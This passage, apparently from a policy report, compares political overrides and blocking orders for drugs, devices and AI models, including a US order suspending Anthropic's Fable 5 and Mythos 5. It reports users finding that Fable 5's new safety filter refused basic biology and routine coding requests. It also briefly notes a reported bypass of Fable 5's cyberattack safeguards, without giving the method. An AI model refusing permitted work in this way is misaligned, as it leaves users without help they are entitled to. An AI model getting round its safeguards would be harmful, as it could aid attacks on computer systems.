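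Two of the older studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed deal more directly with politics. Carpenter found in 2002 that media coverage and wealthy patient groups were associated with faster FDA reviews, and that elected officials seemed to matter less. The other study, from 2011, found that the party in the White House made no difference to how the FDA treated its committees' advice. Neither study shows whether the resulting approvals were worse.

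Pressured decisions could fail more often and still do more good than harm. Suppose political pressure gets ten drugs approved that the FDA would have refused, and three prove harmful, compared with one in ten among ordinary approvals. Patients also gain seven good drugs they would not otherwise have had, so whether the pressure does harm overall depends on how much the three hurt patients and how much the seven help them.

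Researchers can rarely make that calculation because they know little about refusals. Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their sample, partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them. No database records patients who died waiting for a drug in the way that adverse-effect databases record patients who fell ill after taking one.

### What a proper study would need

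A researcher would need a full list of decisions, including refusals and delays, with a log of every contact from politicians. Officials would have to record those contacts before anyone knew how the product turned out, or the log would have the same bias as the news coverage. The researcher would also need the reviewers' recommendation from before the pressure began, to tell whether a drug was approved because it was good or because a senator called.

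Politicians also choose which products to push. They may favor drugs for desperate patients, which are riskier to begin with, so the study would need pressure that varies for reasons unrelated to the product. Forrest and colleagues recommend designs that imitate a randomized experiment. The study could compare drugs due for a decision just before an election with drugs due just after, using the official due date because the FDA can't easily move it.

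Sample size may be the hardest problem. About 5 percent of the drugs in Schick and colleagues' study ended in a safety withdrawal. A study would need roughly 430 pressured approvals and as many unpressured ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Downing and colleagues counted only 222 new drugs and biological products in a decade. The public knows of only a handful of safety holds on AI models, which is too few for a statistical answer for now.

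### The government's approval of Grok

The best-known AI case in which political pressure reportedly reversed a government agency's caution involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologized. In August WIRED reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had dropped a planned partnership with xAI after the posts. Late that month it reported that a senior GSA official had told staff in an internal email that the White House wanted Grok back on the list of approved products as soon as possible. Grok was soon available to agencies again, and in September the GSA announced a deal to offer it for 42 cents per agency.

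Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of the government. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million, which the department had announced within a week of the Hitler posts. The Pentagon went ahead, and in January 2026, while several governments were investigating or blocking Grok for producing sexualized images of real people, Hegseth said it would run on the department's networks.

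The Grok case resembles the medical cases more than the Anthropic dispute, because xAI wanted the sale and the buyer hesitated. The reported email is fairly strong evidence that the White House intervened, but it does not show that the GSA would otherwise have kept Grok off the list permanently. A listing also just allows agencies to buy a product, and each agency still decides whether to use it.

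The offensive posts are a reason to worry about Grok's reliability, but they came from a public account on a social network, not from government work. Finding out whether the approval was a mistake would require giving Grok and its competitors the same government tasks and comparing their errors, including less visible ones such as a wrong figure in a benefits case or a bad summary of an intelligence report.

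## How overrides and blocking orders have been reversed

A bad decision does less harm if someone can undo it quickly. The FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine after 79 days. Other disputed decisions have lasted from two weeks to more than two years, and in one case a court then overturned the reversal.

Release overrides and blocking orders have both been reversed. In two release overrides, FDA leaders let a knee implant onto the market over their reviewers' objections, and Brazil's Congress allowed a cancer pill that the country's drug regulator had never approved. The US government has issued blocking orders against an emergency contraceptive and two AI models that their makers wanted to sell.

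### The Menaflex knee implant

Menaflex is a crescent of cow collagen that surgeons stitch into a damaged meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. The body absorbs it and is supposed to grow new tissue in its place. Its maker, ReGen Biologics of New Jersey, had tested it in a randomized trial against the standard operation, trimming away the damaged part. According to the FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), patients with the implant had more tissue in the joint a year later, but they did no better on pain or function.

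ReGen applied for 510(k) clearance, so it had to show only that Menaflex was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. For the comparison it chose surgical meshes, including one for repairing shoulder tendons. FDA reviewers objected that none of the meshes had to work in a weight-bearing joint like the knee. The agency rejected the implant in 2006 and rejected a second application in August 2007.

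A few months later, four members of New Jersey's congressional delegation wrote to the FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, to complain about the review. The head of the FDA's legislative office later described the pressure from Congress as the most extreme he had seen. Von Eschenbach met the company in January 2008 and urged his staff to move quickly on a third application.

The reviewers recommended rejection again. Daniel Schultz, who ran the FDA's device center, took the question to a panel of outside experts instead. ReGen had complained of unfair treatment, so he did not let the reviewers speak at the meeting. The panel judged Menaflex about as safe and effective as the meshes, and Schultz cleared it on December 18, 2008.

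The clearance drew criticism within three months. On March 6, 2009, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the lobbying, and Senator Charles Grassley demanded an explanation the same day. In *Grassley asks for an accounting of contacts between FDA and device maker* (2009), published by his office, he said he had seen emails that "make it look like the device maker was calling the shots". The FDA's new acting commissioner ordered an internal investigation.

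In September 2009, the investigators reported that they had found no sign that anyone had ordered Schultz to clear the device, and he denied being coerced. But they concluded that outside pressure had affected the process, and that Schultz had relied almost entirely on the panel without answering his own reviewers' objections. They could not tell whether the pressure had changed the result, so they recommended a new scientific review.

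A new team of FDA scientists decided that Menaflex was not equivalent to the meshes after all. The meshes reinforce damaged tissue, whereas Menaflex is meant to grow tissue to replace what the surgeon has removed. In October 2010 the FDA (2010) announced that the clearance had been a mistake. It left the implant on sale while it prepared to withdraw the clearance, which a spokesman told DOTmed News could take up to a year. The FDA formally rescinded the clearance in March 2011, about 27 months after granting it.

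Patients fared fairly well. The FDA said surgeons would probably not need to remove the Menaflex implants, because the body absorbs them. A second outside panel had generally considered the device safe, though some members doubted that it worked. Some surgeons thought the agency had overreacted. One, who had followed his original implant patients for more than 15 years, told Rapp (2010) that the FDA should have left the device on the market and required a study of its effectiveness.

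ReGen went bankrupt, and one of its investors, Ivy Sports Medicine, took over the implant and ReGen's lawsuit against the FDA. On September 26, 2014, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for Ivy in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell*, in an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice.

Kavanaugh held that the FDA had used the wrong procedure, without deciding whether Menaflex worked. Congress had let the agency move a device into the highest-risk class, which would take it off the market until the manufacturer proved it safe and effective, but the FDA first had to announce its plan and invite comments. It had skipped this step by claiming an inherent power to correct its own mistakes.

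The FDA argued that political pressure had tainted the original decision and justified an exception. Kavanaugh answered that any such exception would require a clear legal or ethical violation, and the agency had not disciplined anyone. He added that members of Congress had lobbied on both sides, and that speaking up for constituents is a proper part of their job.

Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, arguing that because the FDA had cleared Menaflex without inviting comments, it should have been able to correct the error the same way. Under the majority's reading, a mistaken clearance stays "frozen in place" until the agency completes a longer process. Her objection applies to any law that would allow release overrides, because mistakes will last longer if officials can grant permission faster than they can withdraw it. Congress had already eased the problem for devices in 2012. *Court of Appeals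 Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority* (Mullen, 2014) explains that the FDA can now reclassify a device by administrative order, which usually takes less work than a regulation.

Ivy announced the first American operation with the relaunched implant in November 2015, according to Orthopedics This Week's *Collagen Meniscus Implant Reaches U.S. Patients* (2015). The large device maker Stryker bought Ivy the following September. Orthopedics This Week (2016) called this "a happy ending" after one of the most heavy-handed uses of FDA power it had covered in a decade. It is unclear whether Stryker still sells the implant, but the National Library of Medicine's *Collagen Meniscus Implant CMI* lists one size, under Ivy's name, as no longer in distribution.

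The disputed clearance has meanwhile helped other products reach the market. The investigators had warned in 2009 that this would happen, because each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next. In May 2017 the FDA (2017) cleared a larger version of the implant as equivalent to the one Schultz had cleared in 2008. A different manufacturer then compared its implant, RejuvaKnee, with that larger version, according to Innolitics, and the FDA (2024) cleared it in October 2024. Both devices depend on a decision that the FDA once called an error, though neither is known to be unsafe.

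### Plan B

Plan B One-Step is an emergency contraceptive taken within about three days of sex. In 2011, American pharmacies could sell it without a prescription only to customers aged 17 or over. The manufacturer, Teva, asked the FDA to drop the age limit, and the agency's scientists agreed. On December 7, Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, to refuse.

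Sebelius argued that some girls can become pregnant at 11 and that Teva's studies did not show that girls that young could use the pill correctly on their own. Hamburg said publicly that the evidence was good enough for all females who could become pregnant. President Obama, who faced reelection the next year, said he had not taken part in the decision but supported it.

Sebelius had the legal power to overrule Hamburg, but she needed a reason that the evidence could support. Edward Korman, a federal judge in Brooklyn, ruled on April 5, 2013, that she did not have one. He called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and said that the pill would be among the safest drugs sold without a prescription. Very few 11-year-olds would ever buy it, but the restriction required pharmacists to keep it behind the counter, so even adult women needed identification and an open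 pharmacy to get it.

Korman gave the FDA 30 days to lift the restrictions. The administration appealed, and in the meantime the FDA lowered the age limit for Plan B One-Step to 15. In June the administration largely stopped contesting the order, and on June 20 the FDA approved the pill for sale without any age limit, 18 months after Sebelius's order.

The 2013 reversal did not help women who had been unable to get the pill on a weekend in 2012, and nobody knows how many unwanted pregnancies the delay caused. A blocking order can therefore do permanent harm even when the product is easy to release later.

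### Phosphoethanolamine in Brazil

For about two decades Gilberto Chierice, a chemist at the University of São Paulo, gave cancer patients free capsules of synthetic phosphoethanolamine, a substance the body also makes. No proper clinical trial had tested whether it worked. When the university stopped handing out the capsules in 2014, patients sued, and judges ordered it to supply the capsules to thousands of them.

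Brazil's Congress then passed a law that let people with cancer take the pill if they had proof of their diagnosis and signed a consent form. It also allowed companies to make and distribute the pill before the drug regulator, Anvisa, had approved it. Anvisa objected, but President Dilma Rousseff signed the law on April 13, 2016, four days before the lower house voted to impeach her.

The Brazilian Medical Association challenged the law in the Supreme Court, which suspended it by six to four on May 19. The majority held that the state's duty to protect health barred it from releasing a medicine without studies of its safety and effectiveness, and that Congress could not make technical judgments that belonged to Anvisa. The dissenters would have let terminally ill patients keep using the pill. The court struck down the law in October 2020.

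By then doctors had some evidence from a trial that the state cancer institute in São Paulo had begun in 2016. The institute stopped enrolling patients in March 2017. Of the first 59 patients it could evaluate, only one had responded. The law was in force for 36 days, and the capsules had already circulated for years, so the law probably caused only a small part of the total harm. The main danger was that patients would give up chemotherapy for an ineffective pill and lose months of treatment that no court ruling could restore.

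### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license.

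This was a blocking order. Anthropic had tested the models and decided to sell them, and the government stopped it. The episode shows how quickly a government can take a model off the market and let it return, but not what would happen if officials forced the release of a model its developer had withheld.

The alleged flaw, found by researchers at Amazon, was a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent his letter, threatening criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

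The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By 12:25 a.m., about seven hours later, Kahn (2026) had reported that both models were offline.

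Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It said that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. The administration believed the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

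Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, one of its founders, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The list had about 100 organizations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, whereas about 200 firms had had access to Anthropic's Mythos models earlier that month. Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed offline.

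On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded him.

Anthropic had made at least one technical change, adding a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also stops more harmless requests, especially in routine programming, and sends them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions in biology.

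The company also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing capacity for their research. It also agreed to tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto quotes Lutnick's letter as extending Anthropic's commitments to "future models" and reserving the right to require a license again "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

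Anthropic said it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so some of these promises were not new. But it had made them voluntarily before, and now it risks losing access to its market if officials decide it has broken them. The order ended after 18 days, but the government kept much of the power the order had given it.

The interruption also hurt people the order was supposed to protect. Nextgov reports that the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, as did companies that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic says, they lost a useful tool for two weeks or more and gained little, but if it was serious, the pause may have prevented an unknowable number of attacks.

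### Speed, route and remaining damage

The FDA's withdrawal of the Menaflex clearance appears separately in this comparison because a court later reversed it too.

| Decision | Kind | Time until reversal | Who reversed it, and why | Damage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menaflex clearance, December 2008 | Release override | About 27 months | The FDA, because the implant was not equivalent to earlier devices | Patients had received an implant of doubtful benefit |
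| Menaflex rescission, March 2011 | Withdrawal of the clearance | About 3.5 years | The D.C. Circuit, because the FDA had skipped the required procedure | The maker was bankrupt; the implant was off the US market for over four years |
| Plan B age limit, December 2011 | Blocking order | 18 months | A federal judge, because the evidence did not support the limit; the FDA then complied | Women who could not get the pill in time |
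| Phosphoethanolamine law, April 2016 | Release override | 36 days to suspension, 4.5 years to final ruling | Brazil's Supreme Court, because nobody had shown the pill was safe and effective | Patients may have delayed real treatment |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, June 2026 | Blocking order | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 18 days for everyone else | The Commerce Department, after negotiation and a new filter | Lost access, more refusals, and lasting commitments to the government |

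Negotiation was the fastest route, but it settled only this dispute. No judge has decided whether export control law lets the government take a model away from Americans as well as foreigners, so another developer would face the same uncertainty. Anthropic's lawsuits over its supply chain risk designation are still going after months, but the split rulings so far give other companies some idea of their rights.

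Courts can act quickly if they are willing to suspend a decision before ruling on it. The Brazilian court suspended the law allowing the cancer pill within 36 days, then took more than four years to reach a final ruling. If the law had stayed in force, companies could have sold the pill during that time. A developer that loses its first request for a temporary order may therefore have lost the part of the case that matters most, even if it wins the final ruling.

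The type of permission also affects how quickly an agency can reverse a decision. Emergency authorizations like hydroxychloroquine's are temporary, and the FDA can revoke them when the evidence no longer supports them. A 510(k) clearance has no end date, and the FDA spent years arguing over whether it could rescind one. Congress could give any release override for an AI model an expiry date, so that the model would go offline unless officials justified the override again.

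Five reversals are too few to establish how long the next one will take. The sample also includes only disputes that ended in some kind of correction, so it leaves out bad decisions that nobody reversed.

### Why a hosted model can disappear in hours

The files of a hosted model stay on the computers that run it, so users cannot keep running the model after the developer withdraws it. To withdraw it, the developer configures those computers to refuse requests for the model or send them to another one. This is why Anthropic could remove Fable 5 from every country in one evening and restore it almost as easily.

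Customers could also use Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a full withdrawal depended on those services too. Withdrawal is much harder when a copy runs on systems that the developer cannot reach, like the Pentagon's version of Claude.

Being able to withdraw a model in hours is of little use if the people who control the decision take months. Suppose a faulty model does $10 million of damage a day. If the developer can shut it off after seven hours, the damage is about $3 million. If the developer must wait 36 days for a court to suspend the order, as in Brazil, the damage is $360 million. If reversal takes as long as the FDA took with Menaflex, the damage exceeds $8 billion.

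A developer that released a hosted model under a government order could be in that position, because it would know how to turn the model off but might break the law by doing so. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security already tells agencies to make sure that companies cannot disable systems the military depends on. Officials have a good reason for that rule, since a system that fails during a battle can kill people. But because of the rule, the speed of the Fable 5 withdrawal is little guide to how quickly a military release override could be reversed. Anthropic withdrew the models within hours because the government had ordered it to shut them off.

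### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weights model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) takes up roughly one or two terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once other people have the files, the developer cannot see who is using the model, block requests or fix their copies.

Anyone who keeps a copy of a released model can put it back online, even if a court orders the developer to take down the original files and most law-abiding users delete their copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 percent of them delete it, ten copies remain. Meta had this problem in March 2023, when someone leaked its LLaMA model about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

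People with a copy of the weights can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. A new filter like the one Anthropic built for Fable 5 would not help, because users of open weights could leave it out. Large models need expensive computers, which keeps many people from running them, but a criminal group or foreign government can rent or buy what it needs.

The danger from a published model may shrink with time, because defenders can repair the weaknesses it is good at exploiting, and after a year or two it may add little to what other models can do. But attackers already have the model while defenders make those repairs. A blocking order against open weights therefore has to come before publication, and a court has to stop a forced publication before the developer uploads the files.

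### What stays out after a model is withdrawn

Withdrawing a hosted model stops new requests but does not erase the answers it has already given. If an attacker used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 to find a weakness in a bank's software, he still knew about it on June 13, and the bank could protect itself only by repairing the software. If someone has learned how to make a biological weapon, the situation is worse because there may be no equivalent repair.

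Stolen data is just as hard to recover. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network and copy its patient records, the thief still has the records after the model is shut off and can sell them many times. Similarly, an agency that used a model to compile surveillance files on thousands of people would still have the files after losing the model. A court could order the agency to destroy them, but those people would have to trust that the agency had found every copy.

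Competitors can also save a hosted model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The imitation will usually be weaker than the original, but the original's developer cannot switch it off. If a competitor publishes the imitation's weights, some of the original's abilities become permanently available even though the original's own files never leaked.

A developer can repair some of this damage if it has kept records of how people used the model. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate ways around the safeguards. After a withdrawal, it could search those records for dangerous requests, close the accounts involved and warn the owners of vulnerable software. The publisher of open weights has no such records. However, keeping these records requires customers to trust the company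 with their private requests.

A company that had used Mythos 5 to find and repair a weakness before June 12 also remained better protected after the model went offline. The NSA and the other defenders lost only the chance to find more weaknesses with it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organizations that badly needed to test their own systems, since stronger AI could no longer be contained. He overstated the point, because the order also cut off any attackers who were using Fable 5. But Nextgov reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show similar abilities, and no American order could take those offline.

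## How overrides change what developers test, report and withhold

If a developer skips tests because it expects officials to ignore the results, a court can't recover the missing results by reversing the override later. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed that the same problem arises inside companies, where a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out.

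"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a project usually approves whatever her subordinate proposes, so he has real authority without the formal kind. In the paper's model, both investigate several projects, and he learns how good they are with probability e and she with probability E. If she learns, she picks her own favorite. If only he learns, she approves his, which is worth b to him. Raising e is therefore worth (1 − E)b to him per unit, and he stops when the extra effort would outweigh that. He investigates less when she is more likely to know enough to overrule him.

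This applies only when nobody knows in advance what the subordinate will find. When everyone already agrees that something is wrong, as with embezzlement, closer supervision makes people behave better. For AI developers, this suggests that officials can safely enforce tests a company has already promised to run, but that overriding the company's conclusions may discourage it from looking for faults nobody has thought of yet.

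### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an AI model has a hazard, and its developer finds it with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. If the developer finds the hazard, it holds the model back. A hold that stands is worth b to the developer, for instance because it avoids a scandal. Officials override the hold with probability p, and the developer then bears a liability L, because victims can show that it knew of the hazard. Its expected gain is

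e[(1 − p)b − pL] − e²/2

and its best effort is e = (1 − p)b − pL, or zero if that is negative. With full indemnity, the government covers the liability, so L is zero. The table uses b = 0.8 and L = 0.4.

| Chance of override | Effort with liability | Effort with full indemnity | Share of hazards that holds stop, with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
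| 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 75% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If officials overrode half of all holds and the developer kept testing as hard as before, holds would still stop 40 percent of hazards. Because the developer also tests less, they stop only 10 percent. Out of 100 hazards, the developer holds back 10, officials knowingly release another 10, and 80 go out because nobody found them, so counting overrides would miss most of the policy's damage.

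At a 50 percent chance of override, indemnity doubles the developer's effort from 0.2 to 0.4. It can't bring effort back to 0.8 because half of the developer's holds are still overridden.

The result depends heavily on assuming that a developer bears no liability for a hazard it failed to find. If courts made the developer pay 0.4 for undiscovered hazards too, its effort at a 50 percent chance of override would be 0.6. Developers also have reasons to test that are unrelated to holds. They can repair many faults before release, and customers leave a product that keeps failing. The drop in effort should therefore be largest for hazards that mainly hurt outsiders and are hard to fix.

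In the example, the developer's effort depends on how likely it thinks an override is, so effort can fall even if officials never override anything. Rozenshtein likewise wrote that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) only had to be credible.

A developer that still runs the tests may become more careful about whom it tells. In a model by Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate can share information that makes it easier for his boss to investigate projects herself. If he has the final say, he benefits from sharing, because she may find a worthwhile project when he finds none. If she can overrule him, he shares only if her favorite project would give him a large enough fraction of the benefit he would get from his own. That fraction must exceed his chance of finding his own favorite, so he withholds the information if, for example, the fraction is 0.3 and the chance is 0.8. Similarly,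 a developer might be open with a testing institute that has no power over its releases but guarded with an official who does.

### Holds that cost the developer nothing

Overrides can also produce too many holds. A developer that is sure officials will overrule it can announce a hold, lose no sales, and later point out that it objected.

Suppose a developer places a hold without real evidence. It avoids 0.1 in blame if officials override the hold, but loses 0.3 in sales if they let it stand. Bluffing then benefits the developer once the chance of an override passes 75 percent. In the earlier example, a developer facing liability stops testing once that chance passes two-thirds. Officials who override nearly everything could therefore get many warnings from a company that hasn't looked for hazards, and they would learn to ignore warnings, including any that were real.

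Indemnifying developers whose holds are overridden encourages honest testing, but it also gives them more reason to declare sham holds, unless they have to produce evidence of the hazard to qualify. Without that requirement, a company that wanted to sell a doubtful model could declare a hold, wait for the government to order the release, and have the government cover any lawsuits.

There is no sign that an AI developer has done this. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite a planned launch, and no official was offering to overrule the decision.

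### Who pays for harm after a compelled release

The size of L depends on the law under which the order is issued. Under section 707 of the DPA, codified in the U.S. Code as *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody can be "held liable for damages or penalties" resulting from compliance with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that complied under protest and then won its lawsuit would therefore keep the protection for the period before the ruling.

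Manufacturers of Agent Orange, a weedkiller that the US military sprayed on forests in Vietnam, learned how far this protection extended. One of them, the Wm. T. Thompson Company, at first declined to bid. According to the Federal Circuit's *Hercules Incorporated v. United States* (1994), the government then used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply the chemical under contracts signed in 1967 and 1968. There is no evidence that Thompson knew of the health risks, so this was not an override of a safety hold, but the company had to make a product it had chosen not to sell, using a formula the military supplied.

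Agent Orange could contain dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. From 1979, veterans and their families sued the manufacturers over cancers, miscarriages and birth defects. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the companies agreed to pay $180 million. Thompson's share was about $3.1 million. Hercules, a larger manufacturer, paid about $18.8 million, although it had learned of the danger in 1965 and its product had contained no measurable dioxin since 1966.

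Thompson and Hercules asked the government to repay them. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, 6–2, in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". A company can use it as a defense in court, but the government doesn't have to reimburse a company that settles or loses. The companies also argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover them. Rehnquist thought this unlikely, because federal law forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not provided.

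Justice Stephen Breyer would have let the companies try to prove the promise. The companies said they could not have charged a price that covered the risk, because the government had known much more about the dangers than they did. An AI developer would have trouble making that argument, since it usually knows more about its model's faults than the officials who want it.

Courts also haven't settled whether section 707 covers injuries. *Defending the Producers* (Greenspoon and Class, 2020) explains that courts have applied it to broken contracts, as when an airline sued over planes that arrived late because the manufacturer had served the military first. The judge who approved the Agent Orange settlement doubted that section 707 covered injury claims, and the Supreme Court left the question open. Greenspoon and Class, who work as defense lawyers for manufacturers, argue that it should cover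 them.

A developer could also rely on the government contractor defense, which the U.S. Supreme Court recognized in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), four years after the Agent Orange companies settled. The family of a Marine copilot who drowned after a helicopter crash had sued the manufacturer over the escape hatch. Under this defense, a supplier is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.

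These conditions are hard to apply to AI. Courts have refused the defense where the government bought an off-the-shelf product without taking an interest in the faulty part of the design. Officials could most easily justify an order for an existing model under the DPA, but such an order might leave the developer without this defense. An order to retrain the model to the government's specifications would be harder to justify but would probably protect the developer better. Greenspoon and Class add that the federal appeals court covering California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has limited the defense to military purchases. A developer there probably could not use it after a forced release to the public.

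The duty to warn gives a developer good reason to tell the government about a hazard it has found, but doesn't make it look for hazards. In 1983 a judge briefly dismissed the Agent Orange claims against Thompson and Hercules because neither company had known more than the government about its product's dangers to users. Hercules had removed the dioxin, but Thompson had apparently just known very little. Because a company is liable under this rule for keeping quiet about a hazard it knows of, one that never looked may be as safe from liability as one that looked and gave a warning.

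Makers of emergency medical products have much stronger protection. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, the health secretary can shield them from almost all injury claims that don't involve willful misconduct. Health Secretary Alex Azar did this for Covid-19 products in March 2020, just before President Trump began using the Defense Production Act to order ventilators. The law that shields manufacturers applies only to health emergencies, so Congress would have to pass a similar law to protect AI developers.

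Immunity and indemnity have the same effect on effort in the worked example, because both reduce L to zero. But taxpayers pay the victims under indemnity, while under immunity the victims may get nothing, especially if they can't sue the government either, as the Vietnam veterans could not.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

Covid-19 vaccine makers had this immunity in fall 2020, when they were under heavy political pressure. The Hill's *How scientists saved Trump’s FDA from politics* reports that after the convalescent plasma decision, scientists feared the FDA would authorize a vaccine before the November election, whether or not the data were ready.

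On September 8 the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, published a joint pledge. They would seek approval or emergency authorization for a vaccine only after a large final-stage trial, designed to satisfy expert regulators such as the FDA, had shown it was safe and effective. In effect, they were promising to hold their vaccines back even if politicians wanted them sooner.

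Political pressure also made caution more valuable to vaccine manufacturers, because a vaccine that people distrust is worth little to them. This can offset the effect in the worked example, where a greater chance of political interference makes careful testing less worthwhile. With no liability, raising the chance of an override from zero to 25 percent cuts testing effort from 0.8 to 0.6. If public suspicion also raises the value of a hold from 0.8 to about 1.07, effort returns to 0.8.

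The pledge added little to the companies' obligations, because the FDA already expected large trials. They made it about a week before Azar's office began questioning the agency's draft guidance on two months of follow-up, so it was not a response to that dispute. The White House held up the guidance, but according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the FDA had already given manufacturers the same advice directly, so the delay mainly kept the standard from the public. In mid-October, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in an open letter that the company expected to have enough safety data in the third week of November, and it applied for authorization on November 20.

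Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, had less protection than the companies. White House and health department officials met with him several times and asked for changes to the guidance. He refused, partly because reporters would find out and the public would trust the vaccines less. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, told him that the World Health Organization was proposing to ask for even more safety data.

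Aghion and Tirole describe a similar case, in which a boss can reverse a subordinate's decision, but doing so is so damaging to the boss that it happens only when the stakes are high enough. Publicity made reversals damaging for the White House. Hahn also had a private group of outside experts, including Eric Topol, a cardiologist who had just called for his resignation. They disguised their video calls as a "party planning meeting" and urged him not to quit, but to make Trump fire him if anyone asked him to go too far. Firing the commissioner weeks before an election would have been much harder to explain than quietly changing a guidance document.

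It is unclear how much Hahn's resistance changed the timing. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in the group, believes that a more compliant commissioner would have released the vaccines before the election. Hahn told The Hill that nobody gave him an explicit deadline and that the data arrived only after the election, so there had been no decision to rush.

The pressure resumed in December, after Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine first. The White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, summoned Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. On December 11, Trump called the FDA a "big, old, slow turtle" on Twitter. When Meadows made his unfinished remark about Hahn's position that day, Hahn asked what he meant, and Meadows hung up. Pfizer had finished its main trial by then, so little testing remained that could be skipped.

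FDA staff reviewed about 10,000 pages of Pfizer's data in three weeks, so expecting interference does not seem to have made them work less. The Select Subcommittee reported that morale at the agency "cratered", which could matter more over several years than it did in one emergency.

AI developers can't count on the same conditions. The vaccine makers were eager to sell, had legal immunity, and could point to a respected regulator's standard when they asked for time. A company that withholds an AI model gives up revenue and has to defend a standard it largely wrote itself. Users may also care less about a hidden fault in a chatbot than about one in an injection.

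### What AI developers changed after the disputes

The clearest changes so far are in contracts. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy is a plausible cause, because it set a 180-day deadline and vendors could see that they might lose the business if they refused. His designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk can't be the cause, because several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by then.

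Competition, rather than fear of punishment, could explain the same behavior. Google and Anthropic had both loosened their military restrictions before Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI may have made its deal with the Pentagon because it worried about becoming the next target or because it saw a chance to take a competitor's customer.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by looking at what companies do where no government contract is at stake. A developer that fears retaliation might loosen its rules for ordinary customers and stop criticizing officials, while one that only wants the Pentagon's business has little reason to do either.

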